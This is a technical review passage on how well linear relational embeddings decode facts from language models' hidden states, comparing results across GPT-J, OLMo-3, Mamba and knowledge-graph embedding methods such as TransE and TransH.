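# Relations that linear maps fail to decode in language models

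## What does it mean to decode a relation with a linear map?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a good model predicts "trumpet". Researchers split such a fact into a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). Decoding the relation means getting from the model's internal representation of the subject to the object. The model normally does this through many layers of nonlinear arithmetic.

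Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations a much simpler calculation gives the same answer as the model. They multiplied the vector that represents the subject by a matrix, added a constant vector, and decoded the object from the result. Each relation has its own matrix and constant vector, so the pair that turns Miles Davis into "trumpet" also turns Cat Stevens into "guitar". For other relations this calculation fails, even where the model answers correctly.

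### From text to token scores

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model behind most of Hernandez and colleagues' results, has a vocabulary of about 50,000. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J) that each add something to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update of one token's vector x at layer ℓ as

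x(ℓ) = x(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here a comes from attention, the only part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. The term m comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last one. The component that does this is the decoder head. It holds an output vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its output vector with the final hidden state: multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, write f(x) for the final state after a text x and g(y) for the output vector of a token y. The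 probability of y is then

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

with the sum running over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The exponentials turn scores into probabilities and leave the ranking of the tokens alone.

By the time the model reaches the end of the prompt, it has already computed a good deal of information about the subject, most of which is in the subject state. This is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, the only token of the name that can draw on all the others. Geva and colleagues applied the decoder head to this state at each layer of GPT-2 and GPT-J, as though it were a final state, and counted how many of the fifty top-scoring tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens at layer 22 included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

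Geva and colleagues also switched off parts of GPT-2 to see where these tokens come from. The share fell by about 88% on average without the early MLPs, and by less than 30% without attention. So early layers, chiefly through their MLPs, add facts about the subject to the subject state. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found a similar build-up in three other models, where answers become easier to decode linearly from the subject state up to about three quarters of the way through the layers, and slightly harder at the very end. Later layers retrieve the one fact that completes the prompt, mostly through attention from the last token back to the subject. A linear map is meant to replace this later part of the computation.

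### The linear relational embedding

For a prompt that expresses a relation, such as "Miles Davis plays the", s denotes the subject state after some middle layer, and o denotes the final state, which is the hidden state at the last token after the last layer. The decoder head reads the object from o. Everything the model computes between s and o is a function F, so o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the context. With c held fixed, F depends only on s.

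F is nonlinear, but it has derivatives. Close to any particular subject state s₀, a first-order Taylor expansion therefore approximates it:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final state changes when the j-th number of the subject state changes slightly. The right-hand side is a matrix times s plus a constant, which is the form a linear decoder needs, though mathematicians would call it affine because of the constant. Xia and Kalita (2025) note in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* that the expansion assumes only that F is differentiable. It would hold even for a model that stored every fact differently, as long as s stayed close enough to s₀.

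Hernandez and colleagues propose something stronger, namely that one matrix and one constant will do for every subject of the relation. To find them, they compute the expansion at eight example subjects, s₁ to s₈, and average:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

Each example gets its own prompt, which first lists the other seven subjects with their answers so that the model is more likely to produce an object of the right kind. Averaging gives the right W and b if the model's departures from linearity cancel out over the subjects, both in value and in slope. There are eight examples because that was the most that would fit for GPT-J on a single graphics card. For most relations, the scores level off after about five.

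The last ingredient is a scaling factor, β. The averaged Jacobian underestimates how far the final state moves from one subject to another, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply W by a number above 1. The finished linear relational embedding (LRE) is

LRE(s) = βWs + b

They fix β once per model, at 2.25 for GPT-J, and choose the layer at which to read s separately for each relation. Later studies differ on this. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, give every relation its own β so as not to put any of them at a disadvantage. So do Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, who pick from six values between 0.5 and 5. (They attribute the per-relation choice to Hernandez and colleagues, whose paper has a single value per model.)

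An LRE's W is computed from the model's own derivatives, whereas a trained linear map, such as a regression, learns to predict o from many pairs of s and o. This is a large part of the LRE's appeal, because a trained map can pick up a pattern in the data that the model never uses. Valer and colleagues instead train their maps to match the model's probabilities over a short list of answers, which avoids what they regard as a crude approximation.

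As a two-dimensional example of the LRE, let the subject state be s = (2, 2), let W = diag(1, 0.5), which keeps the first coordinate and halves the second, and let b = (0, 1). Then Ws = (2, 1). The output βWs + b is (2, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2) at β = 1, and (4, 2) + (0, 1) = (4, 3) at β = 2.

| Token | Output vector | Score at β = 1, for (2, 2) | Score at β = 2, for (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trumpet | (4, 0) | 8 | 16 |
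| guitar | (0, 5) | 10 | 15 |
| piano | (1, 1) | 4 | 7 |

The prediction changes from "guitar" to "trumpet". If b were zero, a larger β would only lengthen the output without changing the ranking. But b, which on its own favours "guitar", stays the same size while Ws grows, so the output turns away from b. At β = 0 the output would be b alone, and the prediction would be "guitar" for every musician. On GPT-J, averaged over relations, such a constant answer agrees with the model 17% of the time. Agreement rises to 43% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 2.25.

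This suggests splitting an LRE's output into two parts. Rohweder and colleagues call the constant the anchor and βWs the subject term. The anchor is the same for every subject, so whatever distinguishes Miles Davis from Cat Stevens has to come through the subject term. Their constant is not quite the original one, however. Hernandez and colleagues leave b unscaled, while Rohweder and colleagues put β inside it:

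b_β = mean of (F(sᵢ) − βJᵢsᵢ)

With this constant the whole prediction becomes

βWs + b_β = mean of (F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ))

so β stretches only the difference between the new subject and the example subjects. (In this form Rohweder and colleagues also use "anchor" for the mean of F(sᵢ), which can confuse.)

In the toy case, suppose W and b came from a single example subject, a guitarist with subject state (1, 2) and final state (1, 2). Then b = (1, 2) − (1, 1) = (0, 1), as before. At β = 2 the scaled constant is (1, 2) − (2, 2) = (−1, 0), and the output for s is (3, 2), where the original formula gave (4, 3). "Trumpet" still ranks first, now by 12 to 10. The two outputs always differ by (β − 1) times the mean of Jᵢsᵢ, which is the same for every subject and is zero at β = 1. This shift can change which token ranks first, so scores from the two versions are not strictly interchangeable.

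### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues judge an LRE by two scores. One, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's top token matches the full model's. In the toy case, if the full model's top token is "trumpet", the LRE matches it at β = 2 but not at β = 1.

Faithfulness measures whether an LRE's answer matches the model's, even when the model is wrong. If a model wrongly identifies Miles Davis as a pianist, a faithful LRE has to make the same mistake. Hernandez and colleagues test only subjects that the model gets right, so the model's answer and the true answer rarely differ in their tests. Rohweder and colleagues keep all the subjects, including those the model gets wrong. Both compare only the first token of the answer, so a map that produces "University" for someone who attended the University of Chicago counts as a match.

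High faithfulness leaves a doubt. The object might be linearly readable from the subject state while the model gets its answer in some other way. The causality score addresses this by running the LRE backwards. Suppose the model gives trumpet for s, with final state o, and guitar for another subject s′, with final state o′. If the LRE describes both correctly, then o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b. Subtracting one from the other removes b and gives the change in the subject state that should turn a trumpeter into a guitarist:

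Δs = s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice edits of this size proved too weak. Hernandez and colleagues therefore drop the factor 1/β and use

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

which for GPT-J makes the edit 2.25 times as long as the algebra prescribes. They replace s with s + Δs inside the model, let the remaining layers run as usual, and count a success if the new object comes out on top. The causality score is the share of successes. After one such edit GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band".

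Inverting W can amplify noise. In the toy case, let o = (4, 3) for the trumpeter and o′ = (1, 2) for the guitarist. The difference o′ − o is (−3, −1), and W⁻¹ doubles the second coordinate, so Δs = (−3, −2). If the second entry of W were 0.001 instead of 0.5, the inverse would multiply that coordinate by 1,000, and Δs would be (−3, −1000). The edit would then lie almost entirely along a direction that barely affects the output. Real Jacobians have many such directions, and they contain mostly noise.

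Hernandez and colleagues therefore use a low-rank inverse. They compute the singular values of W, which measure how strongly it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions, then invert the largest ones and discard the rest. They choose how many to keep for each relation, from 17 to 243 on GPT-J. Keeping more helps up to a point, but in their test causality began to fall beyond 256, while faithfulness, which needs no inverse, held steady.

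Causality and faithfulness scores are not on the same scale. On GPT-J, causality averages 0.81 across relations and faithfulness averages 0.59, and causality is higher for almost every relation. Hernandez and colleagues take this to mean that a linear map can be good enough for a successful edit without fully capturing the computation. That seems right, because an edit only has to push the state far enough towards a target whose final state o′ the experimenter has supplied. A causality score of 0.8 is therefore not evidence that the LRE names the right object for 80% of subjects. Merullo and colleagues nevertheless prefer causality, because early in training a model may give the same token for nearly every subject, and a map that always outputs that token can score high on faithfulness.

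### Origins, and the number of answers

The linear relational embedding is older than the transformer, the kind of network that current language models use. In *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) started from bare symbols and learned a vector for each concept and a matrix for each relation, so that multiplying the subject's vector by the matrix gave a result closest to the vector of the right object. One task was arithmetic on the ten digits, with answers wrapping round after 9. The digits can be placed on a circle, 36 degrees apart, so that "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4 to 7. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, the system completed all 90. Another task used two family trees. Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) also use family relations to explain their aim in *Learning Hierarchical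 Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*. If Pietro is Alberto's father and Giovanni is Pietro's brother, the system should infer that Giovanni is Alberto's uncle. Hernandez and colleagues also treat a relation as a linear operation, but they take the vectors from a trained language model, compute the matrix from derivatives, and add a constant. Xia and Kalita test how well Ws does without b or β, which is closer to the original method.

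In the family trees, a boy called Colin has two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret, but multiplying a matrix by a vector gives only one result. The two vectors closest to that result were the aunts', but closeness alone didn't show how many of the nearest concepts were correct. In *Extracting Distributed Representations of Concepts and Relations from Positive and Negative Propositions*, Paccanaro and Hinton therefore had to add a learned radius for each relation and count every concept within that distance of the result as an answer.

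Work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of such facts, has standard terms for how many subjects go with how many objects:

- One-to-one: each subject has one object and shares it with nobody. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, give "capital of" as an example.
- Many-to-one: several subjects share an object, as many landmarks lie on one continent.
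- One-to-many: a subject has several objects, each of which belongs to it alone. "Is the father of" is one, since a man may have several children and each child has one father.
- Many-to-many: both at once. Colin has two aunts, and an aunt may have several nephews and nieces.

Direction matters here. Turned round, "is the father of" becomes "has the father", which is many-to-one because siblings share a father.

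A dataset may not reflect any of this. Hernandez and colleagues list a single object for each subject, even for the colour of a fruit that comes in several colours. Their 991 people have 968 different fathers, so the father relation is nearly one-to-one in the data, although it is many-to-one in life. We can describe the data for a relation by its answer range, which is the number of distinct objects, and by k, the mean number of subjects per object. For landmarks and continents, the range is 5 and, with 947 landmarks, k is about 189. For fathers, the range is 968 and k is barely above 1.

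## Which relations fail, and which succeed?

Hernandez and colleagues built a dataset of 47 relations in four groups to test how widely the LRE works. Most later LRE studies reuse all or part of the dataset.

| Group | Relations | Facts | Facts GPT-J gets right | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | a country's capital, a company's chief executive |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | a fruit's colour, the tool for a task |
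| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | a verb's past tense, an adjective's opposite |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | the gender associated with an occupation |

The relations in the bias group record stereotypes, such as doctors being men, so GPT-J counts as right when it repeats the stereotype. Six of the factual relations come from Wikidata, a public database, and the other twenty from CounterFact, an earlier collection for testing edits to a model's knowledge. Hernandez and colleagues wrote the remaining groups themselves. The relations range in size from 19 presidents with their years of birth to 994 people with their mothers.

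LREs are scored only on facts that GPT-J gets right. A fact qualifies if GPT-J, after seeing eight examples of the relation, gives the correct object for a new subject. About half of the facts pass this filter. GPT-J can name the chief executive for about 90 of the 298 companies, and the mother for about 183 of the 994 people. So when an LRE fails on a fact that passed, the reason can't be that GPT-J doesn't know the fact.

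The filter also leaves some very small test sets. Of the 24 countries in the capital relation, eight are used to estimate the LRE and GPT-J gets the other 16 right, so each country tested changes the score by about six percentage points. Each published score is an average over 24 trials with different random sets of eight examples, which reduces some of this noise. The model doesn't seem to need to know the eight example facts, since Merullo and colleagues found that examples it gets wrong produce LREs as good as examples it gets right.

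For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues pick the layer with the best causality score. This probably lowers faithfulness a little, because a different layer may be best for faithfulness. The chosen layers all lie in the first half of GPT-J, from the embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) to layer 11 of 28.

### Scores on GPT-J

These are selected results, from the most faithful LRE to the least.

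| Relation | Answer range | Faithfulness | Causality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective → comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Occupation → associated gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Verb → past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country → largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country → capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Substance → phase of matter | 3 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Athlete → sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Person → university | 69 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
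| Person → instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Landmark → continent | 5 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| City → country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Star → constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Landmark → country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Product → company | 30 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Superhero → archnemesis | 90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Task → tool | 51 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Pokémon → evolution | 44 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
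| Person → mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Person → father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Hernandez and colleagues list scores for 46 of the 47 relations. Faithfulness is above 0.6 for 22 of them and below 0.5 for 15. Thirteen of those 15 are factual, and the other two are the tool for a task and the type of person who does a task, at 0.49. Average faithfulness is 0.83 for bias relations, 0.78 for linguistic, 0.64 for commonsense and 0.48 for factual.

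Still, some of the highest-scoring relations are also factual, and factual relations that look alike can score very differently. The LRE decodes a country's capital in 88% of cases, but a city's country in only 44%.

A middling score can also be worse than it looks when most of a relation's answers are the same. Merullo and colleagues drop the continent relation from their analysis because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. A map that output "Antarctica" for every landmark would therefore beat the LRE's 0.56. This is still true after filtering to the landmarks GPT-J gets right. About 800 of the 947 landmarks pass the filter, and only about 250 of the 947 are on other continents, so at least two-thirds of those that pass are in Antarctica.

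Faithfulness and causality are both low for chief executives, fathers, mothers and Pokémon evolutions. The LRE seldom predicts the object, and edits based on it usually fail. For tools, the LRE predicts the model's answer for only 29% of tasks, but 76% of edits succeed in swapping one tool for another. The matrix W must therefore capture something useful about this relation, even though the complete LRE rarely ranks the right token first. Constellations are unusual because their causality score (0.27) is well below their faithfulness score (0.41). The only other relation with lower causality than faithfulness is the comparative, where both scores are close to 1.

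The worst failures are also consistent. Over the 24 trials, the standard deviation is 0.03 for chief executives and fathers, compared with 0.16 for a person's native language and 0.20 for the year of a president's election. No layer of GPT-J gives a good LRE for chief executives. The wording of the prompt also seems to matter little, at least for the four relations that Hernandez and colleagues rephrased. Four ways of asking for a capital give scores between 0.84 and 0.87, and three ways of asking for a person's occupation give scores between 0.41 and 0.46.

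Hernandez and colleagues observe that linear maps do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. They suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. The observation fits chief executives, fathers, mothers and the makers of products, but not Pokémon evolutions, tools or the cities where companies have their headquarters, which all score below 0.3. The superhero-to-person relation scores 0.44 even though its answers are people. The number of answers cannot fully explain the failures either, since the past tense relation has 76 answers and scores 0.95.

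### Simpler maps

Some simpler map might work as well as the LRE, or might succeed where it fails. Hernandez and colleagues tried four alternatives:

- **Identity.** They apply the decoder head directly to the subject state s. This works if the object is already the top-scoring token there.
- **Translation.** They add the same vector to every subject state, namely the mean of o − s over the examples. Older word-vector models made this kind of arithmetic famous, because in them the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same for every country.
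- **Regression.** They fit a trained linear map to eight pairs of s and o.
- **LRE on the raw embedding.** They use Jacobians as before, but start from the subject's vector before the first layer.

The ordinary LRE is the most faithful of the five methods in every group of relations. It is more faithful than translation, so W contributes something that a constant shift does not. Its lead over the raw embedding fits the earlier evidence that the first layers add facts to the subject state.

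The win over regression is less impressive. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so W has almost 17 million, and eight pairs are far too few to determine them. A Jacobian gives a whole matrix from one example. The comparison therefore shows that Jacobians need less data, but not how a regression with hundreds of examples would do. None of the five methods scores above 0.06 on chief executives.

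Some relations still fail when the maps are trained on more facts. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, trained linear maps for all 47 relations on GPT-J, using three-quarters of the facts in each. They trained the maps jointly, in a compressed form that makes the relations share parameters. On the remaining facts, the maps did worse than always giving the relation's most common answer for 13 relations, and matched or beat it for the other 34. Some of these failures may come from the compression, so the results don't establish how well a separate map for each relation could do.

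Hernandez and colleagues made a similar comparison for the edits behind the causality score. An edit could succeed trivially by writing the new answer into the subject's position for later layers to copy. To check for this, they replaced the subject state with the final state o′ of the other subject, and separately with the output vector of the new object's token. They also inserted the other subject's own state s′, which a perfect edit would produce, as an upper limit. In the relations they plot layer by layer, the LRE's edits do about as well as inserting s′ and behave differently from the two trivial replacements, so where an LRE works, it supplies a usable substitute for the other subject's state.

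### The same relations on OLMo-3-7B

GPT-J dates from 2021, and a newer model might represent these facts differently. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B, a 2025 model, for the 28 relations whose subjects are named things such as people, countries and companies. They included no commonsense or linguistic relations. The table compares their faithfulness scores with those of Hernandez and colleagues for 17 of the 28.

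| Relation | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Company → chief executive | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Person → father | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Person → mother | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Superhero → archnemesis | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pokémon → evolution | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Country → currency | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Star → constellation | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Superhero → person | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Name → gender | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Company → headquarters | 0.21 | 0.54 |
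| Person → university | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Product → company | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Landmark → country | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Country → capital | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| City → country | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Landmark → continent | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Country → largest city | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Of the 28 relations, 19 score higher on OLMo-3 than on GPT-J, and the average rises from 0.52 to 0.66. The biggest gains are for the country of a city or a landmark, followed by the maker of a product, the continent of a landmark and the headquarters of a company. Most of these counted as failures on GPT-J, but all of them succeed on OLMo-3 except headquarters, which is middling.

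Chief executives, fathers and mothers remain at the bottom, at 0.05 to 0.07. Archnemeses and Pokémon evolutions also stay low. A few relations get worse, notably currencies and the gender of first names, though the gender relation has only 19 names. The order of the relations is similar on both models, with a rank correlation of about 0.78 (1 would mean an identical order, 0 no connection).

The newer scores also narrow the observation about people and companies. The relation from products to companies now scores 0.68, so relations with companies as answers don't necessarily fail. The three worst relations all have people as answers.

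However, the two studies measure faithfulness differently, so a higher score doesn't show that OLMo-3 is more linear than GPT-J. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues try 36 combinations of layer and β and keep the one that scores best on the same subjects they report results for. They also include facts that the model gets wrong, which could raise or lower a score. They ran GPT-J too, but they report relation-by-relation scores only for OLMo-3, so it is unclear how much of the rise for headquarters or landmarks is due to the model.

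Differences in procedure can change the scores substantially, even on a single model. When Christ and colleagues re-estimated the LREs on GPT-J from eight examples, mean faithfulness was 0.41, against 0.59 in the original study by Hernandez and colleagues. Christ and colleagues compare the map's output with the true answer instead of the model's answer. They report scores of around 0.3 for both the inside and outside colours of fruit, while Hernandez and colleagues report 0.65 and 0.78.

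The difference in protocol strengthens the evidence that LREs fail on chief executives and parents. Picking the best of 36 settings on the test subjects themselves should inflate an LRE's score, yet these three relations still score close to zero. They are the failures that most need an explanation. A theory that relied on headquarters or landmarks would have weaker support.

### Other models and architectures

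Hernandez and colleagues also estimated LREs on GPT-2-XL, which is smaller and older than GPT-J, and on LLaMA-13B, which is larger. The rank correlations between the models' faithfulness scores are:

- GPT-J and GPT-2-XL: 0.85
- GPT-J and LLaMA-13B: 0.71
- GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B: 0.58

The order is thus fairly similar across the models, and differs most between the smallest and the largest. Some of the difference may come from the filter, since each model is tested only on the facts it gets right. GPT-2-XL gets only about 15 chief executives right, and LLaMA-13B about 156.

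Causality scores show a similar pattern on two earlier OLMo models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. From best to worst, the five relations that Merullo and colleagues single out are largest city, currency, headquarters, chief executive and constellation. Their causality scores on GPT-J follow the same order, at 0.99, 0.98, 0.49, 0.31 and 0.27.

Evidence from a different kind of map comes from Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. They fit trained linear maps by ridge regression, a form of regression that penalises large weights, in Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They use three-quarters of each relation's facts for fitting. On the rest, they measure how much closer the map brings the subject's vector to the direction of the object's vector o:

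Δcos = mean of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

Across 28 relations, this score correlates with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the model, though a score of 0.6 does not mean that the map decodes 60% of the objects correctly. The score is 0.62 for chief executives, 0.69 for fathers, 0.92 for the makers of products and 0.94 for the countries of landmarks. Products and landmarks also do well on OLMo-3, while chief executives and fathers do not.

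Constellations are an exception, scoring 0.92 even though their LREs are mediocre on both GPT-J and OLMo-3. The map may move a star's vector towards constellations in general without ranking the right one first.

Lu and colleagues then asked the models about invented subjects, such as the chief executive of a made-up company called Dalete Systems, where the right response is to decline. Across 15 relations, the models made up answers more often for relations with a higher Δcos, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Perhaps a model has a general rule for landmarks that yields a plausible country even when the landmark doesn't exist, but has no such rule for chief executives. The correlations fit this idea but do not test it directly.

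An LRE can also fail where another linear map succeeds. Valer and colleagues moved from named subjects to whole sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B for a sentence's language, its tense, whether it is subjective and whether it is true. The LRE performed nearly as well as their trained linear maps only for truth. For tense, the trained maps reproduced both models' answers well, with F1 scores above 0.9 (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect), but the LRE did not. The two methods needed different prompts, which may account for part of the gap. Either way, the LRE's failure on tense does not show that a linear map cannot read tense from these models.

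All of these models are transformers. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested the LRE on Mamba-2.8b, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. They estimated each LRE from five examples. Faithfulness exceeds 0.5 for 10 of the 26 factual relations on Mamba, compared with 11 on Pythia-2.8b (a transformer of the same size) and 13 on GPT-J. So neither the successes nor the failures seem to depend on attention. On both Mamba and Pythia, the LRE does badly on relations with many possible answers.

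## Do relations fail because a subject has several answers, or because there are many possible answers?

A relation can have many answers in two senses. A fruit may come in several colours, so one subject has several correct objects, although there are only a handful of possible colours. A person has one father, but different people mostly have different fathers, so the relation has hundreds of possible objects.

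If relations fail because a subject has several correct answers, linear maps should fail on fruit colours and succeed on fathers. If they fail because there are many possible answers, the reverse should hold. On GPT-J, faithfulness is 0.78 for the outside colour of a fruit and 0.07 for fathers, which favours the second explanation. But other relations with dozens of possible answers score above 0.9, which counts against it.

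### Why a translation cannot reach two objects

The worry about several correct objects comes from work on knowledge graphs. TransE, the system that Bordes and colleagues built, learns one vector for every entity and one for every relation in a database of facts. A relation acts as a translation. With s for the subject's vector, r for the relation's and t for the object's, a true fact should satisfy

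s + r ≈ t

In training, TransE takes a true fact, swaps the subject or the object for a random entity, and adjusts the vectors until the true fact fits better than the false one by a set margin. Bordes and colleagues chose translations mainly because databases contain many hierarchies. In a drawing of a family tree, for example, the step from parent to child always points down the page, and siblings sit close together.

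Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, worked out what happens if the fit is exact. Suppose a man has two children, with vectors t₁ and t₂. Then

s + r = t₁ and s + r = t₂, so t₁ = t₂

The two children have the same vector, so the system can no longer distinguish them in any other relation. Many-to-one relations cause the same problem for subjects. If s₁ + r = t and s₂ + r = t, then s₁ = s₂, so two landmarks on the same continent get the same vector. TransE's training does not require an exact fit, so the vectors need not be identical, but Wang and colleagues argue that training still moves them closer together.

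Their own system, TransH, gives each relation a direction w, of length 1, that the relation ignores. It removes each vector's component along w,

s⊥ = s − (w·s)w

and asks a translation d to connect only what is left, so that s⊥ + d ≈ t⊥. For example, let w = (0, 1), and put the father at (1, 2) and his children at (3, 1) and (3, 5). Without their second coordinates, the father is at (1, 0) and both children are at (3, 0), so d = (2, 0) leads to both. The children still differ in the full space, where other relations can use the difference.

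Wang and colleagues tested this on FB15k, a sample of the Freebase database with 1,345 relations. About a quarter of these fall into each of the four types, from one-to-one to many-to-many. TransH did better than TransE on the three types in which a subject or an object has several partners. But it also improved by more than 60% on one-to-one relations, where it should have no advantage under this argument. Wang and colleagues suggest that better vectors in one part of the graph help the rest. That is plausible, but it means the improvement is not clean evidence about the effect of having several answers.

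A model can also fail to learn a relation that it is able to represent. Bordes and colleagues compared TransE with an older system that has two matrices for each relation, one for subjects and one for objects. The older system can represent everything TransE can and more, but on FB15k it placed the missing entity among its top ten guesses 40% of the time, compared with 47% for TransE. Bordes and colleagues think the extra freedom made it harder to train.

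### What a matrix can do

A translation preserves the distance between any two subject states, but a matrix can merge them, because Ws₁ = Ws₂ whenever W(s₁ − s₂) = 0. For example, if two trumpeters have subject states (2, 1) and (2, 5), the matrix W = diag(1, 0) deletes the second coordinate and maps both to (2, 0). Adding a constant afterwards keeps them equal. So a relation being many-to-one doesn't prevent an LRE from decoding it, and this may be part of why LREs are more faithful than translations.

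Several tokens can score highly against the same LRE output, although one-to-many relations look harder because a matrix gives only one output for each subject. The LRE's output is a final state, which the decoder head compares with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. In TransE, by contrast, the output has to be close to the object's own vector.

In Paccanaro and Hinton's family trees, Colin has two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret. Suppose the output vectors are (2, 0) for Jennifer, (0, 2) for Margaret and (−1, 1) for another relative. If the LRE's output for Colin is (3, 3), the scores are 6 for Jennifer, 6 for Margaret and 0 for the other relative. Both aunts get the highest score, although their vectors are at right angles.

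The full model has the same restriction, because it also computes its prediction from a single final state. A linear map that produced the same final state would give Jennifer and Margaret the same probabilities as the model does. Having several correct objects therefore cannot, by itself, prevent a linear map from decoding a relation. The map may still fail to produce the right final state from the subject state, but this can also happen when there is only one correct object.

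### Near-ties

Several correct answers can lower faithfulness in another way. Suppose a model has to name the colour of an apple, and only three tokens matter. A linear map reproduces the model's scores with small errors:

| Colour | Model's score | Model's probability | Map's score | Map's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2.0 | 37% | 1.85 | 33% |
| green | 1.9 | 33% | 1.95 | 36% |
| yellow | 1.8 | 30% | 1.8 | 31% |

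No probability moves by more than about four percentage points, but the top token changes from red to green, so the apple counts as a complete failure under faithfulness. If the model had given red a score of 6.0 and the map had made the same errors, red would have gone from 97% to 96%, and the apple would have counted as a success.

Even a good linear map can score badly when a model divides its probability among several answers, either because they are all right or because it hasn't learned the right one. One could check for this by comparing all the probabilities instead of only the top token. Hernandez and colleagues propose testing LREs on the model's whole distribution over possible objects.

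The 47 relations in "Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" hardly test one-to-many relations, because the dataset lists one object per subject. The paper argues that this doesn't matter, since it compares the LRE's prediction with whatever object the model predicts. This is right for each fruit it tests, but the listed colour also affects which fruits it tests. The paper drops a fruit if GPT-J gives a different colour from the listed one, even a correct colour. Of the 22 fruits left after choosing eight examples, GPT-J gives the listed outside colour for only about 12. It may have given another correct colour for some of the other ten. If so, the fruits that remain are mostly those with one dominant colour, for which GPT-J is less likely to rate two colours almost equally.

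With that caution, faithfulness on GPT-J varies widely among relations that often have several reasonable answers. It is 0.88 for the language of a country, 0.78 for the outside colour of a fruit and 0.69 for antonyms, but 0.49 for occupations, 0.30 for a superhero's archnemesis and 0.29 for the tool for a task. Near-ties between answers could partly explain the last three scores.

Multiple answers per subject are a poor explanation for the worst failures. A person has one father and one mother, and a company usually has one chief executive at a time. A model's training text may name several chief executives for the same company because the position changes hands, and the model could give them similar scores, but this doesn't apply to parents.

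### Word pairs with several answers

A proper test needs data that lists several objects for one subject. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) does this for some of its words. It has 40 relations with 50 entries each, ten relations in each of four classes:

- Inflectional: changes of grammatical form, such as a verb and its past tense.
- Derivational: new words built from old ones, such as an adjective and the noun ending in "-ness".
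- Encyclopedic: facts about the world, such as capitals and animal sounds.
- Lexicographic: relations of meaning, such as synonyms, antonyms, and wholes and their parts.

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, doubled the size of BATS and paired each word with each of its answers. This gave an average of 125 pairs per derivational relation and 965 per lexicographic relation. They took word vectors from GloVe, an older system with one fixed vector per word, and from two transformers, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. They gave the transformers each word on its own and used the final-layer vectors.

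Their test uses two matrices per relation, L for subjects and R for objects. A relation is perfectly linear if the vectors e₁ and e₂ of two words satisfy

Le₁ + Re₂ = 0

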